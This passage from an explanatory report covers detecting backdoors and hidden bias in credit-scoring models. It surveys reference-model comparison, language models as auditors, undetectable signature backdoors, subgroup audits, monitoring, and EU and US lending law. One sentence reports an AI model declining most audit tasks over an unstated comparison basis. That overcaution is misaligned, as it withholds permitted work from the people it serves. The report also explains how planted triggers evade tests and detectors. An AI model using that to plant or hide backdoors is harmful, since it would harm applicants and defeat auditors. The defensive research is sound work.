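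The model file also narrows down which combinations of columns can matter, because two columns can interact on the log-odds scale only if they appear on the same path through at least one tree. A model with 500 trees, each four levels deep, has at most 8,000 paths with at most six pairs of conditions each, so a program has to list no more than 48,000 pairs. The examiner can then pick out the pairs that combine age, or a likely proxy for it, with a value that few applicants have. Many libraries also record how many training rows reached each branch. A branch that very few rows reached but that changes the score sharply is worth testing with real applicants.

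Since the rule may be spread across many trees, the examiner should measure their combined effect. This takes only four predictions, for the same application at ages 22 and 40, each with and without the code. If the code adds 3.0 to the log-odds of denial at age 22 and 0.6 at age 40, the interaction is the difference, 2.4.

In a scorecard, the examiner looks for a column that is the product of two others. It may have a harmless-sounding name such as "customer segment", so the examiner has to read the program that calculates each derived column. Some lenders use separate scorecards for different kinds of customer, so the effect of every column can depend on the column that assigns customers to scorecards. Comparing the scorecards shows whether a code subtracts 5 points on one and 80 on another.

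### Comparing the model with a clean one

A large difference between groups may come from what Reese and colleagues call a "natural" trojan, a misleading shortcut that a model learns without an attacker. A reference model trained on trusted data should learn such shortcuts too, so comparing it with the suspect model helps distinguish natural shortcuts from planted rules.

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) developed such a comparison in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, for a consumer protection authority that suspects a training service. The authority orders a model from the service, specifying the data and the training method. It also trains a small pool of clean and deliberately poisoned models itself and measures how much they differ from one another. The suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models. The authority sets the threshold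 that best separates the clean models in its pool from the poisoned ones.

This method often separated clean and poisoned models completely with fewer than 30 models in the pool, but Berta and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers. The best version also required the service to use adversarial training, which trains the model on deliberately altered inputs. A service that recognised the order as a test could supply a clean model.

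A lender could combine this idea with the column search. It would train ten models on trusted data with different random starting values, run the same candidates through all of them and the vendor's model, and list the candidates for which the vendor's model treats the groups more differently than any of the ten does. The ten models have to be trained with the same settings as the vendor's, because a clean model trained with different settings can look suspicious. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which analyses the weights of language models, reports that two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above its alarm threshold. Its original false-alarm rate had been measured only on models trained in one way.

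Backdoors that require two conditions may be harder to detect by comparing a suspect model with a reference model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a reference language model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed. One backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On one of the two measures, its trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above the benign average, and near misses scored 3.7. Another backdoor acted only when a prompt both claimed federal employment and asked for a policy position. Its trigger prompts scored 7.0 and its near misses 3.7, the narrowest gap among the four backdoors the researchers trained. The two backdoors also involve different subjects, so the second condition may not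 be the only reason for the narrower gap.

### Language models as auditors

In November 2026, several studies used language models to examine other models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested for a hidden subgroup bias. They trained small neural networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage. One network learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. It estimated their odds of death at about a fifth of the odds estimated by a network trained on unbiased records.

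With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra identified this subgroup almost exactly in all six runs. It raised one false alarm in six runs on the unbiased network. The three runs that could only request predictions did as well as the three with full access to the network, including its weights. Without the tool, and with a one-sentence instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks because the request didn't specify a basis of comparison. It declined none when a longer instruction told it to choose a defensible basis and continue.

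Liu and Yang wrote a script that also found the subgroup. It took under a second, although it placed the age limit at 70. They designed it knowing what form the bias took, whereas Astra devised its own search. All six successful runs were on the same network, so they show that the method is repeatable but not how often it would succeed on other biases.

This experiment had no trigger. Astra's approach might still help find one, although nobody has tested it on a backdoor, because it involves testing the network on an artificial population in which every yes-or-no characteristic is equally common. In a similar population of loan applicants, a code that almost nobody uses would appear as often as any other.

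Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested a triggered rule in networks that decided whether a radiotherapy planning request could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. Requests that named a missing anatomical structure needed a physicist, but three networks had learned to send them to automated planning if the treatment volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. This rule has the same form as the lender's backdoor, with the missing structure in place of the group and the narrow range of volumes as the trigger.

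Given the written protocol and the weights but no tools, Claude Opus 5.5 found the rule in one of the three networks. With up to 150 test requests instead of the weights, it found the rule in a different one of the three. But it named all 15 flaws that had no trigger. Of five healthy networks, it cleared two without being pressed for an answer and one tentatively after its time ran out, raised a false alarm on the fourth, and reached no verdict on the fifth.

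One test ran the networks on about 400,000 requests and compared their answers with the protocol. It identified all three triggered networks, even though it left out the range that contained the trigger. Those networks made 354 to 473 errors outside that range, while the healthy networks in the panel made at most three. A lender can't fully copy this test because no protocol gives the right decision for every applicant, but it can check a model against any fixed lending rules in the same way.

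Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, examined updates to a small language model that writes code. The backdoored updates redirected web requests when the prompt contained a secret phrase. A script summarised the change in the weights on one page, and a language model compared that page with a description of what the update was supposed to do.

| Study | Hidden flaw | What the auditor used | Flaws found | False alarms |
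|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Yang | Subgroup bias, no trigger | Calculations, with or without weights | 6 of 6 runs | 1 of 6 runs |
| Nusrat and Nusrat | Triggered rule | Weights | 1 of 3 networks | 1 of 5 networks |
| Nusrat and Nusrat | Triggered rule | Up to 150 test requests | 1 of 3 networks | 0 of 1 network |
| Bulut | Triggered rule | Summary of the weight change | 40 of 47 updates | 7 of 320 updates |

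Bulut's method found none of 48 backdoors in adapters, which are small add-ons that modify a model without replacing its weights. When the language model instead read a comparison of the old and new models' outputs on six example tasks, it found 41 of those 48, and 46 of the 47 in full updates. In an earlier experiment by Bulut, a language model picked the backdoored model from a pair in 17 of 17 cases but flagged only 2 of 17 when it examined each model alone. A lender that receives an updated credit model should therefore keep the old version and compare the two.

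Even a false-alarm rate of 2.2% matters when backdoors are rare. If one update in 100 had a backdoor, about 28% of the updates flagged at Bulut's rates would contain one. None of these studies tested a rule that required both a trigger and membership in a demographic group, and none used a credit model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that testing a model's decisions cannot, in practice, reveal some backdoors. One of their constructions works with any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model changes its decision only when small details of the application contain a valid signature. An examiner who can submit applications but cannot read the model would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original,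 so the column search would fail in any practical amount of time. The proof does not cover an examiner who can read the model file.

Their stronger construction stays undetectable even to someone with full access to the weights and the training data. But they prove this only for random Fourier features and a simple neural network with one hidden layer, both of which rely on randomly chosen features. The first proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The second assumes that it is hard to find a fully connected cluster hidden in a random graph. Neither proof covers boosted trees or scorecards, and nobody has shown that such a backdoor exists for them.

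The proofs rule out detection but not prevention. If the trainer supplies only computing power, the lender can choose the random numbers itself and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. This does not help a lender that also depends on the trainer's expertise to design the model.

Training the model a little further is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature backdoors can survive it. *CatBack* tested a stronger treatment against ordinary tabular backdoors, which removed 90% of the neurons in parts of two transformers and then briefly retrained them. On the Adult census dataset, the backdoor's success rate fell to 25% in one transformer, about the share of people who have the target label anyway, but was still 84% in the other.

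The lender can also make each application less precise before passing it to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise, which works if the lender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Noise in the loan amount would disrupt a trigger in its last digits but not one in a category such as loan purpose. Sorting the values in every column into ten bands removes more detail. Twenty such columns can hold only about 66 bits, too few for an ordinary digital signature, which needs several hundred. Simpler triggers, including the lender's code, can still work after banding.

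### The hardness of auditing every subgroup

The column search assumes that the examiner knows which groups to compare. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show why checking a few obvious groups is not enough. In their example, a classifier approves only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it approves half of men, half of women, half of Black applicants and half of white applicants, yet it rejects every Black woman. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common fairness methods often satisfied the test for each attribute but left substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

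The number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, so 18 attributes define 262,144 groups and 50 define about 10^15. The main obstacle is computation rather than data, since the sample needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a mistreated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels at least slightly better than a trivial guess, without assuming that any rule predicts them well. The two problems are equivalent because a model treats a group differently exactly when the group's description helps predict who the model denies. Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple rules such as "young and a tenant", so an examiner should not expect a fast method that always succeeds.

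But a lender's data may be easier to audit than the worst case. The equivalence between auditing and prediction holds for each dataset, so an ordinary learning program that can solve the prediction problem on the lender's data can also audit the model. Kearns and colleagues did this with simple regression on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. An auditor can easily count denials to confirm that a group the program finds is mistreated, but the program may miss such a group. In Liu and Yang's experiment, a decision tree missed the biased subgroup that an exhaustive search found.

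A subgroup audit of ordinary applicants would also overlook the lender's backdoor. Kearns and colleagues measure a violation by multiplying the group's share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate. Young applicants with the code make up 0.02% of all applicants, and the model denies 90% of them compared with 26% overall, which gives a violation of 0.00013. The ordinary age gap gives a violation of 0.008, about sixty times as large, because young people make up a fifth of applicants and the model denies 30% of them.

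An examiner who suspects a particular trigger can add it to every test application and mark each applicant whose decision changes. The examiner then trains a small decision tree to predict the marks from the other columns. If the backdoor targets young tenants, the tree may identify that group even if no one thought to test it.

### Monitoring live decisions

Auditors who search for a backdoor before deployment have to guess the trigger. Once the model is in use, anyone who exploits the backdoor has to submit the trigger, so the lender's records will contain it. Reese and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for this kind of threat, as well as checking where data and models came from.

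*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a check that needs only two predictions per decision. The model scores the application as submitted, then again with the protected attributes and their known proxies replaced by values typical of the advantaged group. The system flags the decision if it changes, but the check misses any proxy that nobody listed. On the Adult census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores shifted most covered 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. Barach counts people as harmed if the same replacement would reverse their rejection, so the figures show that ranking decisions by score shift saves reviewers time, not that it finds every unfair decision.

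The lender could extend this check by replacing each of the 20 columns in turn with a common value. For a 22-year-old whom the backdoor has denied, changing either the age or the loan-purpose code would restore the approval, whereas a legitimate denial usually depends on income or debt. With 10,000 applications a month and the trigger rate used above, about 24 young applicants a year would carry the code, and the backdoor would make the model deny about 14 of them a loan. One such reversal could look like an oddity, but 14 that depend on the same rare code are a reason to investigate. The lender should run the same check on approvals, in case the trigger makes the model approve applicants it would otherwise deny.

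Holding back applications because they look unusual is a poor substitute for rescoring. Bi and colleagues point out that inputs with a trigger may overlap heavily with ordinary ones, and such a screen can exclude legitimate members of small groups, as screens of training data do. Rescoring avoids this exclusion if the lender uses it only to choose decisions for review. It detects the harm after the decision, so the lender has to be able to reopen a denial, and it cannot detect a trigger that nobody has used yet.

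## Group data and legal duties in credit scoring

An examiner has to know who belongs to a group to measure a trigger's effect inside and outside it. This is easy for the lender's backdoor, because lenders routinely record dates of birth. It is harder for characteristics such as ethnicity, which most consumer lenders do not record and are often not allowed to ask about.

An examiner without group data can still add a suspected trigger to every application and look at what the applicants whose decisions change have in common. They might have short credit histories and live in a few postcodes. But the examiner has to know or estimate their ethnicity to establish that most of them belong to one ethnic group.

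### What a lender may record

| Characteristic | European Union | United States, consumer loans |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Ordinary personal data | The lender may ask |
| Sex | Ordinary personal data | The lender generally may not ask, but must for most home loans |
| Race or ethnicity | Special category | The lender generally may not ask, but must for most home loans |
| Religion | Special category | The lender generally may not ask |

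EU law gives stricter protection to special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age, sex and income are not among these categories, so an EU lender can test for the backdoor in the worked example under ordinary data-protection rules. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive bars lenders from using special categories to assess creditworthiness, so they have little reason to collect such data.

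Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), sets the US limits. It makes an exception for self-tests, in which lenders check their own compliance. A separate part of the regulation requires larger lenders to ask small-business loan applicants about their owners' ethnicity, race and sex. In May 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes these rules, raised the threshold for that duty from 100 to 1,000 loans a year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. The CFPB also removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders report. Those reasons would have helped an outside examiner look for unexplained refusals.

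### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A lender that builds its own credit model is both, while one that buys a model is normally only the deployer.

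Article 10 of the Act requires the provider to record where the training data came from, examine them for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce that bias.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring a search for backdoors. A high-risk system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its outputs. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and model poisoning (tampering with pretrained components). The term "unauthorised third parties" fits a dishonest data broker better than the lender's own management.

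These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and changed the rules on sensitive data. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring.

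The amendment also replaced the old permission to use special categories of personal data for bias checks with a broader one, Article 4a. The old permission covered only providers of high-risk systems, but Article 4a also covers deployers. According to the recitals, it should apply from the Act's general starting date, so that providers can begin checking before the high-risk duties take effect. Until December 2027, the Act therefore permits an EU lender to test its credit model for ethnic bias, but Articles 10 and 15 do not require it to. Even after that date, Article 4a itself does not oblige deployers to test.

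Several of the conditions in Article 4a affect a search for backdoors:

- Other data, including artificial or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. Invented applicants can reveal that a code changes decisions, but not which ethnic group bears the harm, so an examiner can probably meet this condition.
- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data. On a plain reading, the lender cannot send its customers' ethnicity to an outside auditor.
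- The lender must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If it removes a backdoor and then retrains the model, it may have to collect the data again to test the new version.

Some high-risk systems now count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if they meet the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. A lender that buys such a system should ask which poisoning tests support the vendor's declaration of compliance.

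### US fair-lending law

ECOA prohibits lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. Until July 2026, Regulation B also contained an "effects test" for what lawyers call disparate-impact liability. Under this test, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally, could be unlawful unless the lender could justify it.

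An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to move away from disparate impact. The CFPB then removed the effects test in a rule it published on April 22, 2026. According to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency now holds that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. State laws are unaffected. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists New Jersey, Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois as states where regulators can still pursue lenders over effects alone.

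The revised regulation has applied since July 21, 2026, but two lawsuits challenge it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington in May. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

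The change affects a backdoor differently depending on which columns the hidden rule uses. The lender's backdoor uses age directly, so it treats applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Regulation B allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, provided age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. But a rule that denies every young applicant with a certain code, however creditworthy, would be hard to defend as statistically sound.

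A backdoor that works through proxies is a harder case. *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cullen and Dykman, describes a new official comment under which neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics remain unlawful if somebody designed or applied them intending to help or harm a group. An attacker who plants such a backdoor has that intention, but the lender may not know about it. The comment, as the firm describes it, does not settle whether a supplier's intention would make the lender liable.

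An attacker who targeted tenants or low earners would not be using a protected characteristic. Before July 2026, the effects test could still have applied if the rule mainly affected, say, one ethnic group. Under the revised regulation, such a case would have to rest on state law or, for home loans, on the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015.

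### US guidance on model risk

Banking regulators also advise banks on how to validate models. On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

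The new guidance mentions neither poisoning nor backdoors, and its methods suit other problems better. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, but the profit lost to the lender's backdoor would be negligible. At 10,000 applications a month, the backdoor denies loans to about 14 young people a year. The guidance also recommends comparing predictions with real outcomes, but rejected applicants have no repayment records to compare. A backdoor that approves bad borrowers would leave such records, though perhaps too few to stand out.

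The guidance's most useful recommendation for this purpose is "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get the model changed. These experts could search for triggers. The guidance covers conventional credit models and AI models other than generative and agentic ones, so a bank that used a language model to decide on loans would have to choose its own controls.

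### Which duties lead to the trigger

| Duty | Is a test on ordinary applicants enough? | What could expose the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 (bias in data) | Often | Records of where each batch came from |
| AI Act, Article 15 (poisoning) | No | A search for altered rows or hidden rules |
| ECOA ban on discrimination | The law prescribes no test | A complaint or an investigation |
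| Regulation B, reasons for denial | The duty applies to each denial | An accurate reason that names the code |
| US model-risk guidance | Usually | Independent experts who try triggers |

Articles 10 and 15 each cover half of the problem. A provider could run a fairness test on ordinary applicants for Article 10 and a standard backdoor detector on all applicants together for Article 15. Both could miss the lender's backdoor, because it barely changes ordinary approval rates and standard detectors have missed most group-conditioned backdoors in tests. Finding it means combining the two tests and comparing the trigger's effect across groups, which neither article expressly requires.

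The duty to explain denials could accidentally expose the backdoor. Regulation B entitles a rejected applicant to the specific main reasons for the denial. If the backdoor rejected a 22-year-old with a good income and little debt, an accurate explanation would name the loan purpose, and an employee might wonder why. Software that picks reasons from a fixed list, without checking what changed the decision, would hide this clue.

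### Estimating group membership

When a lender has no record of ethnicity, auditors commonly estimate it from surname and address. For a group *g*, a surname *s* and an area *a*, the usual formula is

P(*g* | *s*, *a*) ∝ P(*g* | *s*) × P(*a* | *g*).

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to the group, and members of the group are twice as likely as other people to live in the applicant's area. The surname gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and the area doubles them to 3 to 1, so the estimated probability is 75%. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group. This assumption fails if people with certain surnames cluster in certain neighbourhoods.

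*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) used an estimate of this kind, combining a surname classifier with clusters of postcodes, on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The study kept this estimate out of the credit models, but a logistic regression still gave the disadvantaged group favourable decisions at 67% of the rate for other applicants, and a neural network at 58%. The study warns that its estimate contains errors and can itself be biased. The study compared ordinary applicants, so it would not have revealed a trigger.

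In the EU, an estimate of someone's ethnicity is probably special-category data as well, so a lender should expect the conditions of Article 4a to apply.

### Trusted third parties and volunteers

A trusted third party is an independent organisation that holds the group data, so the lender never sees them. The lender runs every application with and without the suspected trigger and sends the third party each pair of decisions under a code number. The third party matches the code numbers to groups and returns only the totals. It has to refuse requests about very small sets of people, because a lender that submits two sets differing by one applicant could work out that applicant's group from the change in the totals.

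The lender should run the trigger tests before anyone anonymises the applications, because anonymising them could remove the trigger. The lender in the southern European study merged postcodes into clusters and ages into five-year bands before it handed over the data. Rare values can identify people, so similar treatment could merge the rare loan-purpose code that acts as the trigger into a broader category.

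This arrangement can conflict with Article 4a if the sensitive data come from the lender, because no other party may access them. A third party that collected the data directly from the people they describe, with their consent, would need its own legal basis.

Asking applicants to state their own group avoids the errors of estimating it, but few may reply. If a tenth of the 10,000 test applicants replied, the examiner would have about 200 members of the target group and 800 others. The difference between the effects would be 48 ± 7 points, compared with ± 2.3 for the full sample. If the group made up 2% of applicants, only 20 of its members would reply, and an effect of 60 points would be uncertain by about 21 points either way.

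People who volunteer may differ from those who don't. This distorts an ordinary comparison of approval rates more than it distorts a trigger test, which compares each person's decision with and without the trigger. The trigger test is still distorted if the trigger affects volunteers more or less than it affects other people, for example because volunteers have better credit histories.

Instead of using customers as volunteers, an examiner could pay members of the public to fill in the lender's form and state their ethnicity, then submit their answers to a copy of the model. Because nobody applies for a loan, this may avoid US limits on what lenders can ask applicants, though a lender should take legal advice first.

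### What misclassification does to the figures

Suppose the examiner has no ages and uses a proxy that flags 80% of applicants under 25 and 10% of the rest. It flags 1,600 young applicants and 800 older ones, and misses 400 young applicants. If its errors are unrelated to the trigger's effect, the effect among flagged applicants is

(1,600 × 60 + 800 × 12) / 2,400 = 44 points,

and among the 7,600 others it is

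(400 × 60 + 7,200 × 12) / 7,600 ≈ 15 points.

The measured difference is about 29 points instead of 48, and the spillover appears to be a third of the effect inside the group instead of a fifth. Even a backdoor with no spillover would appear to have about 3 points of it, because the proxy misses some young applicants and counts them as outside the group.

In general,

measured difference = true difference × (*m*₁ − *m*₀),

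where *m*₁ is the share of flagged applicants who really belong to the group and *m*₀ is the share of unflagged applicants who do. Here these are 66.7% and 5.3%, so the proxy preserves 61% of the difference. With a smaller group, more of the flagged people are outsiders. If only 5% of applicants belonged to the group, the same proxy would shrink 48 points to 14.

That can decide whether a search succeeds. The search through three-column triggers used 200 applicants from each group, and a difference had to reach about 5.5 standard errors to be convincing. A measured difference of 29 points would be nearly 7 standard errors, but the examiner would dismiss a difference of 14 points as chance because it would be only 3.5.

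An examiner who knows the proxy's error rates can correct the measured difference by dividing it by 0.61. This restores the 48 points, with an interval of ± 3.5. Matching the precision of recorded ages would take more than twice as many applicants. The error rates have to come from people whose group is known, such as volunteers. If the proxy identified only 60% of young applicants but the examiner assumed 80%, the corrected difference would be 39 points instead of 48.

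The correction fails when the proxy's errors are related to the trigger's effect. This is likely if the lender has removed age and the backdoor relies on the same columns as the examiner's proxy.

| How the backdoor identifies its targets | True effect, under 25 and 25 or over | True difference | Measured effect, flagged and unflagged | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By recorded age | 60 and 12 points | 48 points | 44 and 15 points | 29 points |
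| By the examiner's own proxy | 56 and 7.5 points | 48.5 points | 72 and 0 points | 72 points |

In the second case the proxy exaggerates the difference instead of shrinking it, and dividing by 0.61 would give 117 points. A figure above 100 is impossible and so a clear sign of related errors, but smaller distortions would look plausible. The examiner can reduce the risk by building the proxy from information that the model never receives, such as first names, which are somewhat predictive of age.

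### What to ask of a vendor

The US guidance recommends that a bank understand the design and development data of a vendor's model, even if the vendor does not share its code, data or methods. The contract therefore has to provide any access an examiner will need.

If a lender substantially modifies a purchased system and so becomes its provider, EU law now requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing. Providers must also have written agreements on information and technical access with the companies that supply their models, tools, services and components. Training data is not on that list, so a lender that builds its own model should write a data broker's duties into the contract. A lender that only uses a vendor's model has neither right against the vendor and has to negotiate for access.

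The vendor should keep the same batch records and file hashes that a lender needs for its own training data, and record where the labels came from. If the vendor refuses to show the rows, it could let an independent reviewer see them, or at least supply counts for every value by batch, age group and label. These counts would expose the lender's code, though a dishonest vendor could leave the poisoned rows out of the counts.

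The lender should also have the right to require the vendor to retrain the model without a specified batch of training data, and to do the control runs needed to interpret the result. The contract should state who pays for these runs, because otherwise the vendor has a reason to refuse them when the lender suspects a backdoor.

To give the lender query access, the contract should provide a copy of the model that runs on the lender's own computers and returns scores as well as decisions. It should expressly permit the lender to submit altered and invented applications, since standard terms may forbid this, and to keep the old version of the model after each update.

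Finally, the vendor or the lender has to log each application exactly as the model received it, along with the score, the decision and the model version. For a tabular foundation model, the log must also include the example rows. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months. At 10,000 applications a month, six months of logs would contain about 12 young applicants with the trigger, 7 of whom lost a loan because of it. Over 25 months, the logs would contain about 50 such applicants, about 30 of whom lost a loan because of the trigger, which is enough for a reviewer to recognise a pattern.
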